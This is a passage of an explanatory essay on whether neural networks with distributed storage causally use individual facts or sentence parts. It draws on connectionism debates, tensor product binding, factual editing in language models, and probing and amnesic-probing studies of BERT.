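The conclusion applies only to networks that store information in a widely distributed way, whose hidden units individually have no natural interpretation, and whose builders offer them as theories of thinking itself rather than of the hardware underneath. Ramsey and colleagues took no position on whether human memory is like that. They accepted that a reader who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs could conclude instead that such networks are bad models of people.

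The fifth step is the most open to objection. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes from this that they do not exist. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that it was a judgement call whether to say that beliefs do not exist or that they exist but have been misdescribed. Stich went further in *Do True Believers Exist?*, where he came to suspect that the claim "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false. The third step, however, is the one that matters here.

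O'Brien and Opie start from much the same facts about weights as Ramsey and colleagues, but infer that all the stored information acts at once. Ramsey and colleagues infer that no one can sensibly say whether any particular stored proposition acts. Both arguments draw conclusions about the stored contents from facts about the weights, and the codes in the table show why that is risky.

When Network A receives "Fish have gills", ten of the 16 input units are at zero, so 40 of the 64 weights between the input units and the hidden units have no effect on the answer. These include the weights from the seventh and eighth input units, which only sentences about dogs activate. Changing those weights could change the network's answers about dogs but not its output for "Fish have gills", so whatever they store about dogs plays no causal role in producing that output.

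This separates a group of facts from the rest, but not one fact from another. "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" activate many of the same input units, so weights that help store one are also used when the network answers the other. That doesn't mean the stored judgement about paws affects the answer about fur. In the two-weight network, both weights helped produce the response to cue A, but the stored answer to cue B made no difference to it. To find out whether one stored fact affects the answer about another, a researcher has to vary the first and keep the rest as fixed as the network allows.

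### Descriptions above the level of weights

Egan thinks the argument fails at the third step, which moves from "no discrete part represents the proposition" to "the representation of the proposition plays no causal role". This follows only if a representation has to be discrete to have effects. Ramsey and colleagues give no argument for that assumption, and a state spread over the whole network might still have effects.

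She also compares beliefs to genes. Geneticists say that a particular gene causes sickle cell anaemia, although the complicated chemical structure that realises the gene may not be a unit in any law of biochemistry. Likewise, a belief could be a single item in psychology even if it is scattered in the theory of networks. The comparison is a good defence of that possibility, but it doesn't provide the method needed in Clouseau's case for telling which belief was the cause.

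Others looked for such a method in higher-level descriptions. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, had already proposed that the numbers in a connectionist model correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. If so, concepts should show up in patterns over many units, not in single units or weights. Clark, in *Beyond Eliminativism*, argues that a good higher-level description can group mechanisms that differ physically, and that talk of beliefs may do this even if it picks out no discrete states inside an individual. For example, "running five minutes fast" can be true of both spring-driven and quartz clocks, and it explains why their owners arrive early.

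Clark's point also counters another objection in the 1990 paper. Indefinitely many networks could store the fact that dogs have fur, and Ramsey and colleagues held that these networks have nothing in common that connectionist theory could describe. Later experiments by Laakso and Cottrell, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, make this doubtful. Networks with different structures developed strongly similar activation patterns when trained on the same task. Two networks can therefore differ in every weight and still sort their inputs in much the same way.

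Ramsey and colleagues considered whether the belief that dogs have fur could be the pattern of hidden-unit activation for that sentence (21, 75, 73 and 12). They objected that the pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. A *disposition* to produce the pattern does last, but Ramsey and colleagues could not see how to interpret the claim that a disposition to respond to one sentence did, or did not, help cause the response to another.

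Clark proposed, in an account that Stich reports and criticises, that a belief caused an action if the agent would not have performed the action without the belief. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would still have dialled without believing that cats have fur. The test does not require finding either belief in the brain.

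Stich objects that people often have more than one sufficient reason for a conclusion. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. Clark's test would then count the belief about the train as idle, even though it caused his conclusion. Ablation has the same problem when a network has a backup unit.

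The test is still useful where no backup exists, and researchers could run it on Network A by retraining the network without "Dogs have legs" and checking whether it still accepts "Cats have legs". Retraining also changes the weights for unrelated reasons, so they would need to compare many runs with the sentence to many without it. If the acceptance rate were lower without the sentence, the stored fact about dogs would have affected the answer about cats. If the rate were the same, the network might not have used the fact, or the other fifteen facts might have been able to replace it.

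Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, tried to answer the 1990 argument by Ramsey and colleagues with a working example. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation, even though that representation has no separate place in the network. If so, distributed storage does not rule out functional discreteness. A defender of the argument can reply that no part of the network is both really distributed and causally separate. The dispute is partly about how much overlap "distributed" requires. Stored items that overlap only a little are easy to separate, but Ramsey and colleagues had in mind a network in which everything overlaps.

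### Tacit knowledge as a common cause

In *Connectionism, Modularity and Tacit Knowledge* (1989), Martin Davies argues that a system can know a rule without explicitly representing it, but the causes inside the system must mirror the derivations in a theory. Where the theory derives several conclusions from one premise, a single state of the system must help cause all the corresponding responses.

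An example from the philosopher Gareth Evans illustrates the definition. A language has ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences. One speaker has learned the meaning of each sentence separately, and another has learned the twenty words and how to combine them. Both understand the same sentences, but damage would reveal the difference, because if the second speaker lost one name, they would stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it.

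Applied to Network A, this raises a possibility that the 1990 discussion passes over: the network may not store sixteen separate facts at all. In the table, every property of dogs and cats has at least four ones in its code, and every property of fish has two. Let n be the number of ones in the property code, and let f be the activation of the third input unit, which is 1 for fish and 0 for the other animals. Two hidden units are then enough:

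H1 is on if n − 10f > 3.5

H2 is on if 10f − n > 6.5

The output is "true" if either unit is on. This hand-built network gets all sixteen sentences right, as well as "Fish have eggs" (whose property code, 11001000, has three ones) and the two new sentences about cats. Switching off H1 makes it classify all seven truths about dogs and cats as false. No change to H1 alone could be described as deleting the fact that dogs have fur, because the network never stored that fact separately. It tacitly encodes something more general, which has a definite causal role, since H1 is active for "Dogs have fur" and inactive for "Fish have gills".

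The right answers alone cannot show whether backpropagation found this shortcut or something messier. But if the network has learned two rules, a search for sixteen representations would fail for a reason unrelated to distributed storage. Davies thought that connectionist networks typically depart from modularity, and that descriptions of their tacit knowledge are only approximately true. On his view, the question of which piece of knowledge produced an answer can have a roughly correct reply, which is less than people ordinarily expect but more than Ramsey and colleagues allow.

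### Editing one fact in a language model

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding a hidden, functionally discrete code in networks like theirs would seriously undermine their argument, and they left it to their critics to find one. Some critics also doubted that anyone could train such a network to recognise even a few thousand propositions. Language models have since learned a vast number of propositions, and researchers have tried to change them one at a time.

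Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) began *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* with a method called causal tracing. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" so that the model failed. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring an internal state from the original run, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Restoring the output of middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject had a particularly strong effect.

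Their editing method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W in one of these MLPs as a memory that maps a key vector k, which stands for the subject, to a value vector v, which carries facts about it. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME finds a value v\* that makes the model answer "Rome", and then changes the matrix:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)·uᵀ / (uᵀk\*)

Here k\* is the key for the Eiffel Tower, and u is that key rescaled to allow for the directions that keys commonly take. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes in proportion to uᵀk, which is small if the two keys have little in common. The edit may change every number in the matrix and still have almost no effect on most other facts.

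This seems to meet the challenge to critics in the 1990 paper, but two findings from 2023 make that less clear. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared the layers that causal tracing identified with the layers where edits worked, and found almost no relation. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing gave little sign that the model stored the fact. So a successful edit does not show that the edited weights held the original fact, because an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere.

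The other finding comes from *MQuAKE*, in which Zhong, Wu and colleagues tested edited models on questions that use the new fact as one step in a chain. For instance, a model edited to name a new British prime minister should also name a different person as the prime minister's spouse. The edited models recalled the new facts well but failed badly on these questions, so by Egan's standard they had gained an answer without the small cluster of beliefs that should come with it.

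Later methods made edits more selective. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) restricts the change to directions that the keys of other facts do not use. If the columns of K₀ are the keys to protect, the change Δ must satisfy ΔK₀ = 0, so that (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀. In practice, the method estimates K₀ from a large sample and protects it approximately. Retraining the two-weight network worked in the same way. It changed the weights by +3 and −3, which cancel for cue A because both of its inputs are +1.

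By the same arithmetic, some facts cannot be isolated. Cue C is half the difference between A and B, so no edit to the weights can change the answer to B without changing the answer to A or C. Similarly, in Network A, the code for "Cats have paws" equals the code for "Dogs have paws" plus the code for "Cats have fur" minus the code for "Dogs have fur". Any change to the first layer of weights that preserves the signals to the hidden units for three of these sentences also preserves them for the fourth. A programmer might still flip one verdict by letting the outputs for the other sentences shift without changing their verdicts, but four hidden units leave little room for this. A large language model has thousands of dimensions in which to separate its keys. How far a single fact can be isolated therefore depends on the size of the network and how the facts are related, and shared weights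 alone do not determine it.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edited models under ordinary conditions, having them answer everyday questions unaided. The edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Much of the gap arose because earlier tests had fed the model the correct words of the answer as it wrote. When the researchers made edits one after another in the same model, the methods broke down by the thousandth edit.

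Even a perfect edit would settle only part of the 1990 argument. If researchers could remove one fact and its immediate consequences while leaving everything else intact, a network with distributed weights would meet the condition that Henry's lost car keys illustrate, and the claim that distributed storage makes beliefs inseparable would be false of that network. Removing a fact is better evidence than replacing it, since a replacement may only hide the original. A failed edit would not show that Ramsey and colleagues were right, because the method might be crude or the network might derive the fact from others, as it may derive "Cats have legs".

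Finding out which belief was at work on a given occasion, as in the Clouseau case, requires evidence from activations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and traced a path through internal features for Texas to the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut that ran alongside this two-step path. Like Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train, the two routes both contributed to the answer. The researchers could tell them apart while the model was running, even though the weights that store the facts involved also store many others.

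## Sentence parts superimposed in one vector

The sixteen facts in Network A overlap in its weights. Contents can also overlap in a network's activations for a single input, so that one vector carries both the subject and the object of a sentence, each spread over all the units. In the 1990s, philosophers argued about whether parts combined this way can have any effects. Their examples use only multiplication and addition, so a reader can check most of the steps by hand.

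The argument began in 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that thought is *systematic*. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Classicists explain this by saying that the thought contains separate representations of John, loving and the girl, much as a sentence contains words, and that mental processes respond to how these parts are arranged. Someone who can have one thought therefore already has everything needed for the other. For this reason, Fodor and Pylyshyn required a complex representation to contain its parts. They thought that a connectionist network without such representations would leave systematicity unexplained, while a network with them would only be a classical symbol system implemented in unusual hardware.

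A network with one unit for each concept can't distinguish "John loves the girl" from "the girl loves John", because both sentences switch on the same units. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that spreading each concept over many units would make no difference. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replied that their argument would also rule out networks that implement Turing machines, which everyone agrees can handle structured sentences. He traced the mistake to the assumption that a concept always has its own fixed set of units. If the pattern for John can vary with John's place in the sentence, the two sentences can produce different patterns.

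### Binding names to roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave a general method for building patterns of this kind. Each part of a structure has a "filler" vector, and each position has a "role" vector. The tensor product of a filler with n numbers and a role with m numbers is an n-by-m grid, made by multiplying each number in the filler by each number in the role. The network represents a whole structure by adding up the grids for its parts.

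Take "John loves Mary" and leave out the verb. Let r₁ stand for the role of lover and r₂ for the role of the one loved:

r₁ = (0.6, 0.8)  r₂ = (−0.8, 0.6)

John = (1, 1)  Mary = (1, −1)

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Mary as loved | −0.8, 0.6 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| Sum, M | −0.2, 1.4 | 1.4, 0.2 |

In a network, the four numbers in M would be the activations of four units. Simply adding the two name vectors would have given (2, 0) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", but M keeps track of who loves whom. Multiplying M by a role vector returns the name in that role:

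M·r₁ = (−0.12 + 1.12, 0.84 + 0.16) = (1, 1) = John

M·r₂ = (0.16 + 0.84, −1.12 + 0.12) = (1, −1) = Mary

This works because the two role vectors are perpendicular and have length one, so multiplying by r₁ keeps John intact and cancels Mary. The matrix can also be used to find which role John fills. Multiplying it by John from the left gives (1.2, 1.6), which is twice r₁, so John is the lover. *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (Guarini, 1996) describes a network of Smolensky's that forms the products, adds them up in a set of "binding units", and retrieves either roles or fillers.

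The parts of Smolensky's structure can be recovered exactly only while the structure stays within the network's capacity. Role vectors with two numbers allow only two independent roles. If the verb were given a third role, (1, 0), reading out the lover would return John plus 0.6 times the vector for the verb. Nesting one structure inside another also takes more units, because the number of entries in the tensor product of three vectors is the product of their lengths.

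### Recoverable but not tokened

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990. Aydede's *Language of Thought* quotes their definition, on which one expression is a classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened", where being tokened means actually occurring. Writing "John loves Mary" requires writing "John", but a network can produce the matrix M without producing the vector for John, and none of the four numbers in M is a 1 or a −1. Fodor and McLaughlin called such parts "imaginary". A decoder can recover them, but on their argument no process can respond to them, because what does not occur cannot cause anything. This reasoning resembles the earlier claim that an unwritten sentence has no effect on a Turing machine.

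Tim van Gelder, also in 1990, thought the demand for tokens came from confusing two kinds of structure. A representation is *concatenative* if it contains its parts, as a written sentence does. It is *functionally* compositional if there are general and reliable procedures for building it from its parts and recovering them. A representation can be functionally compositional without being concatenative. For example, a logician can code the sequence 3, 1, 2 as 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600. The digits of 600 include none of the original numbers, but factorising 600 recovers the sequence. Van Gelder concluded that networks could have compositional representations without having a language of thought.

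However, functional compositionality does not answer Fodor and McLaughlin, because the network itself may not carry out the procedure that recovers the parts. If only a researcher does, the procedure is a probe, and its success does not show that the network uses the parts.

Aydede argued instead that the language of thought hypothesis requires only that representations have a combinatorial syntax and that processes respond causally to it. How a machine physically realises the syntax is a lower-level matter, like the choice of notation in logic. A network that met both conditions without tokening the parts would be a new and interesting kind of language of thought, not a rival to it. This would settle what to call such a network, but not whether its processes do respond to parts that are never tokened. In 1997, Aydede thought nobody yet knew whether that was possible.

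Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a vector has no unique set of parts. M is the sum of a grid for John and a grid for Mary, but also of its top row and its bottom row, and of infinitely many other pairs. Guarini answers that the same is true of sentences. Nothing about the string "Jack loves Jill" stops someone from dividing it into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A classical machine divides it at the spaces because its designers built it to do so, and a tensor product network divides its vectors into fillers and roles for the same reason. This seems right, and it means that nobody can identify a vector's parts from the vector alone.

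### Swapping the roles in one step

If a network had to extract John and Mary before it could do anything with them, classicists could say that the names occur after all, at the extraction stage, and that the processing is classical from there on. But the network can turn "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John" without that stage. Let S be the matrix with rows (−0.96, −0.28) and (−0.28, 0.96). Multiplying M by S on the right gives

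first row: (−0.2, 1.4)

second row: (−1.4, −0.2)

Multiplying the new matrix by r₁ gives Mary, and multiplying it by r₂ gives John. (The first row has not changed because the vectors for the two names have the same first number.) Neither vector appears at any point in the multiplication.

Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, a dissertation arguing that honeybees have a kind of language of thought, shows where such a matrix comes from. In the present example, the derivation is

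(M·r₂)·r₁ᵀ + (M·r₁)·r₂ᵀ = M·(r₂·r₁ᵀ + r₁·r₂ᵀ) = M·S

The left expression describes a classical procedure that extracts Mary and binds her to the role of lover, extracts John and binds him to the other role, and adds the results. The right expression gives the same result using a single weight matrix that combines the extraction and rebinding and is the same for every pair of names.

Although the derivation explains why the network works, Tetzlaff thinks it supports Fodor and McLaughlin. The names appear in the explanation, but nothing in the running network is a token of either one. He makes the point with an example of Smolensky's, a device that works out restaurant bills. It takes the subtotal including tax, the tax rate x and the tip rate p, and it is supposed to add a tip based on the price of the food before tax. One would expect it to work out the food price first. Instead, it computes

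total = subtotal × (100 + x + p) / (100 + x)

If the subtotal is $54, including 8% tax, and the tip is 20% of the food price, the total is $54 × 128/108 = $64. The food cost $50 and the tip is $10, but neither number occurs in the device. Smolensky still regarded the food price as part of a good explanation of the device. For Tetzlaff, the food price explains how someone could have designed the device and why a diner can trust it, but does not describe anything that happens inside it.

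### The parts or the whole vector

Tetzlaff is right that no token of John causes the result of the swap, but information about John could still play a part. A researcher can test this by changing only that information. Suppose a third person, Ruth, has the vector (−1, 1). To put Ruth in John's place without changing Mary's part of the matrix, the researcher adds the tensor product of (Ruth − John) and r₁ to M. The table shows the matrices before and after the swap.

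| Before the swap | Rows | After multiplying by S | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (−0.2, 1.4), (1.4, 0.2) | Mary loves John | (−0.2, 1.4), (−1.4, −0.2) |
| Ruth loves Mary | (−1.4, −0.2), (1.4, 0.2) | Mary loves Ruth | (1.4, 0.2), (−1.4, −0.2) |

Changing the lover in the input changes only the one loved in the output. So the component of M along r₁ affects the result because it carries the lover's identity. This meets the definition of causal use given at the beginning, even though the name never occurs separately. The food price meets the definition too. If the food had cost $60, the subtotal would have been $64.80 and the total $76.80, so the device responds to the food price through the subtotal, although it never calculates the food price.

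This does not by itself show that the parts, and not only the whole matrix, play a causal role. However M is split, multiplying it by S gives the same result as multiplying each piece by S and adding the products. Changing M's top row would change the output too, but nobody thinks the top row is a part of the sentence. The fact that S exchanges r₁ and r₂ doesn't single them out, because S also exchanges the direction (1, 0) with the direction (−0.96, −0.28), and one could describe M as two other fillers bound to those directions. The swap would exchange these fillers just as faithfully.

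Which of the two descriptions is right depends on the rest of the network. If earlier units write names into M along r₁ and r₂, and later units answer "Who is the lover?" by reading along r₁, then John and Mary are the parts the network works with. If nothing in the network before or after the swap distinguishes these directions from any others, there may be no fact about which parts it works with. This extends Guarini's point about "cklov" to causes.

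Van Gelder had tried to derive the causal role of the parts from geometry. He reasoned that a network's behavior depends on its current vector's position in the space of possible vectors, which in turn depends on the sentence's parts and their arrangement. Tetzlaff objects that the position's dependence on the parts may be only mathematical rather than causal, so the argument assumes what it needs to prove. He also cites a study by Servan-Schreiber and colleagues in which networks learned to predict how strings from a simple grammar continue. Strings with similar structures had similar vectors in the smaller networks, but the resemblance was weaker in larger ones.

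Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, looks instead at how the vector was produced. In a network like the one Guarini describes, John's vector does occur in the filler units, just before the network binds it to a role. It helps determine the numbers in M, which determine what happens next. Tetzlaff answers arguments of this type by imagining that the same matrix arises by accident, with no names involved. The network would process it in the same way, so he thinks the history adds nothing to the explanation. That may be true of the network's capacity to swap roles. But an accidental matrix would carry no information about who loves whom, because it would not depend on it. A claim that a network uses information is about ordinary inputs, and on those the matrix does depend on who loves whom.

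Terence Horgan and John Tienson proposed something closer to the definition used here. On their view, the parts need not be causes, as long as the vector carries the information that it has them. Tetzlaff argues that no vector could carry this information. Having John as a part is not a local physical property of M, so a mechanism could detect it only if M represented that fact, and he finds no vector that could represent it. Tetzlaff's requirement is too strong. A fuel gauge carries information about the tank that a driver can act on, although the gauge does not represent any facts about itself. Similarly, M only has to vary with the identity of the lover in a way that later processing responds to.

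Smolensky compared the parts to the notes of a chord. The air carries one complicated wave, but a listener can pick out each note. Tetzlaff accepts that each sound wave is physically present in the chord, but he denies that the same is true of vectors, since a vector can occur when its components never have. He adds that if the components were present, the network would be running a classical procedure in parallel, and the connectionist would still have lost the argument. Connectionists can accept this second point without much regret. Whether the processing counts as classical matters for the theory of mind, but researchers can ask the same questions about what a model uses either way.

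### From active to passive

Smolensky's role vectors are chosen by hand. In 1990, Chalmers tested whether a network could learn to operate on the structure of sentences that another network had compressed. He used sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John". With five possible words each for the subject, verb and object, there were 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones.

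The compressing network was a recursive auto-associative memory, a type of network that Jordan Pollack had invented. It had 39 input units (three words of 13 units each), 13 hidden units and 39 output units. It was trained to reproduce its input at the output, so the 13 hidden activations had to encode all three words. This compressed vector could then serve as one of the three inputs in another round, so the network could compress "is loved" and "by John" into separate vectors before combining them with "Michael". Unlike a tensor product, the compressed vector is always the same size. After training, the network could encode and decode all 250 sentences.

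Chalmers then trained a second network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, to turn the compressed vector for an active sentence directly into the compressed vector for its passive version. He trained it on 75 pairs. When he gave it the vectors for the other 50 active sentences, all 50 output vectors decoded to the correct passive sentence. Going from passive to active also worked for 100% of new sentences.

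Chalmers concluded that the structure was available for processing even though the vectors did not contain the words, and that the network did not first take the sentence apart. The first conclusion is well supported, because a network that had only memorised 75 pairs could not have got the other 50 right. But the test was narrow. The compressing network had already seen the 50 test sentences, so they were new only to the second network. Each word had also appeared in each of its positions about 15 times in the 75 training sentences, so the network had to deal with new combinations but not with new words or with familiar words in new positions. Hadley had proposed a scale of systematicity based on this kind of novelty. Chalmers did not offer the network as a model of learning, since people can form a passive without first hearing more than half of all possible sentences.

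His second conclusion goes beyond what the success rates show. The second network had a hidden layer, which could have separated the names before the network produced its correct answers. Checking this would require examining that layer and intervening on it, as with Ruth above.

Fodor and McLaughlin had anticipated networks of this sort. They argued that a connectionist had to explain why thought *must* be systematic, and that showing a network can be systematic was not enough. The architecture, they said, equally allowed a network that could represent "John loves Mary" only if it could represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. Chalmers replied that a human brain with slightly different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody counts this against human systematicity. He thought the relevant question was whether normal development reliably produces the right wiring. Guarini thinks the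 objection treats connectionist networks too broadly. "Connectionist" covers almost any network, but a tensor product architecture that can bind John to r₁ and Mary to r₂ can bind them the other way round by the same multiplication and addition. Hadley points out that classical symbols do not guarantee systematicity either, unless one also assumes algorithms that can rearrange them, and he asks that connectionists be allowed the same assumption.

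These replies make the two sides look about even on the question of necessity, but they didn't end the dispute. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* maintains that the classicists' conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples, including Chalmers's. According to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), no major classicist had admitted in print that connectionists had explained systematicity. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) was still arguing that Smolensky's solution didn't work.

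### Fitting tensor products to trained networks

In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2019), McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether networks that learn their own codes come to store sentences in anything like Smolensky's way. They studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. In their first experiments, one half of the network (the encoder) compressed a sequence of digits into a single vector, and the other half (the decoder) had to reproduce the sequence from that vector.

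The researchers proposed a set of roles, such as "first from the left" or "second from the right", and fitted filler and role vectors so that the sum of their tensor products came as close as possible to the encoder's vector. With suitable roles, the decoder still produced the right digits when it was given this sum instead of the encoder's vector. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it tests the network's own decoder rather than a classifier that the researchers trained. But because the test replaces the whole vector at once, it doesn't show whether the decoder responds to each part separately.

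The same method gave much less clear results for four networks trained on ordinary English sentences. A "bag of words", in which every word has the same role, approximated their vectors nearly as well as more elaborate schemes. In the example above, this would mean storing (2, 0) without recording who loves whom. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the usual training tasks did too little to make networks encode structure robustly. If they are right, a network's ability to use sentence structure depends on what it was trained to do as well as on its architecture.

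In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2020), Soulos, McCoy and colleagues edited single parts of a vector. Their network translated simple commands, such as "jump twice", into sequences of actions. They let their analysis learn the roles instead of choosing them in advance, and it found a set of fillers and roles that closely matched the encoder's vectors. They then subtracted the tensor product for one word in its role and added the product for another word in the same role. The decoder's output changed as their analysis predicted.

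This experiment carries out the replacement of John by Ruth on a code that a network had learned for itself. It answers Fodor and McLaughlin more directly than the active-to-passive experiment does, since it changes one untokened part and shows a specific effect on the output. It also helps with the problem of rival decompositions, because directions unrelated to how the decoder reads the vector would be unlikely to give the predicted result. However, the fitted tensor products matched the real vectors only approximately, so the network may also have used something that the fitted roles left out. Guarini had expected such a gap. Following Smolensky, he held that, for many networks, only a description of the individual units is complete and exact, while a description in terms of fillers and roles is roughly correct.

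Present-day language models have a vector for each token, so they don't have to fit a whole sentence into one, but they still have to keep track of who goes with what. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied how models answer a question such as "Who loves pie?" after reading a list of people and the foods they love. Earlier work had suggested that models find the name by its position in the list, which would make position a role in roughly Smolensky's sense. The paper found that this method works poorly in the middle of long lists, and that models supplement it with two others. One finds the name through the food it goes with, and the other uses a more direct pointer to the name. Like the backup unit described earlier, these additional methods could hide the effect of editing the positional signal alone.

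## Parts of speech in BERT: tests by removal

Google released the language model BERT in 2018, after training it to predict hidden words in a text from the words around them. The training used no grammatical labels, yet *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) found that a linear probe on BERT's last layer could sort words into twelve classes, such as noun, verb and determiner, with 92% accuracy. This doesn't establish that BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, so Elazar and colleagues erased the information and checked whether BERT could still predict them.

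### Probes that memorise

Researchers had already begun to doubt how much they could learn about a network from a probe's accuracy. Most words nearly always belong to the same class, so a probe that can identify the word from its vector could memorise a tag for each one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can do this. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so that "cat" might always have tag 7 whatever the sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these arbitrary tags. They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones. The table gives their results for ELMo, a predecessor of BERT.

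| Probe | Real tags (%) | Arbitrary tags (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe did almost as well on meaningless tags as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about grammar in ELMo. The control also complicates comparisons between layers. A linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead may exist only because word identity is easier to read there.

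The control has limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on arbitrary tags comes entirely from the probe, since the tags depend on the word and the vectors carry information about which word it is. Belinkov (2021) says in *Probing Classifiers* that the method suits properties of words better than properties of whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to probes that predict whether transplanting a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The adapted control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes beat it.

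Even a perfectly selective probe would not show whether the network uses the information the probe recovers. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed this by training networks on tasks for which a property was useless. The networks were trained to classify whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In one experiment, the training data included only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. A probe recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

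Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When training started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was again nearly the same for both networks. In another experiment, the networks only had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance, though less well in networks with fewer units. It seems that a network with spare capacity can retain information about its input that its task doesn't require.

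### Erasing a property step by step

Elazar and colleagues called their method amnesic probing. For parts of speech it works as follows:

1. Run text through BERT and record the vector h for each word, which has 768 numbers.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the word's class. The probe's weight matrix W has one row for each class, and each row is a direction in the space of vectors.
3. Project every vector onto the space perpendicular to all these directions, so that the probe's scores no longer differ from word to word.
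4. Train a new probe on the projected vectors and project again. Continue until a new probe does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the commonest class.
5. Give the resulting vectors to BERT's output layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

Steps 2 to 4 are a method called iterated nullspace projection, or INLP. For a single direction w of length one, the projection is

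h′ = h − (h·w)w

If w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then h·w = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The product of h′ and w is zero, so a probe that reads along w finds nothing. For several directions at once, let the rows of R be perpendicular directions of length one that together span the rows of W. Then

h′ = Ph, where P = I − RᵀR

and WPh = 0 for every h. (I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged.)

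Deleting directions can harm a network regardless of what information they carry, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. If that did as much damage, they concluded that there was no evidence that the model used the property. A second control addresses the risk that INLP removes other information along with the property. They attached a code for the correct label to each vector after the erasure and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, the label alone was enough to make up for the information INLP had removed.

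### What BERT lost

The table shows the results for six properties in BERT's last layer. Dependency labels describe a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal (%) | After random removal (%) | After restoring the label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
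| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Parts of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Parts of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

(Some figures in the last column are above 94% because the retraining and the added labels help even when nothing is missing.)

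A probe could find the start of a phrase more accurately than dependency labels, but only removing the dependency labels did any harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was 0.085, close to zero. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the two phrase properties are clear examples of information that a probe can read but that can be removed from this layer without harm.

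The sizes of the losses are harder to interpret. The losses were larger for properties whose removal took out more directions (from 22 to 738). Elazar and colleagues warned against using the sizes to rank the properties by importance.

In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it mostly had to copy. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the word hidden, as in BERT's training. Accuracy fell from 57% to 33% after they removed information about the twelve word classes, and to 55% after random removal.

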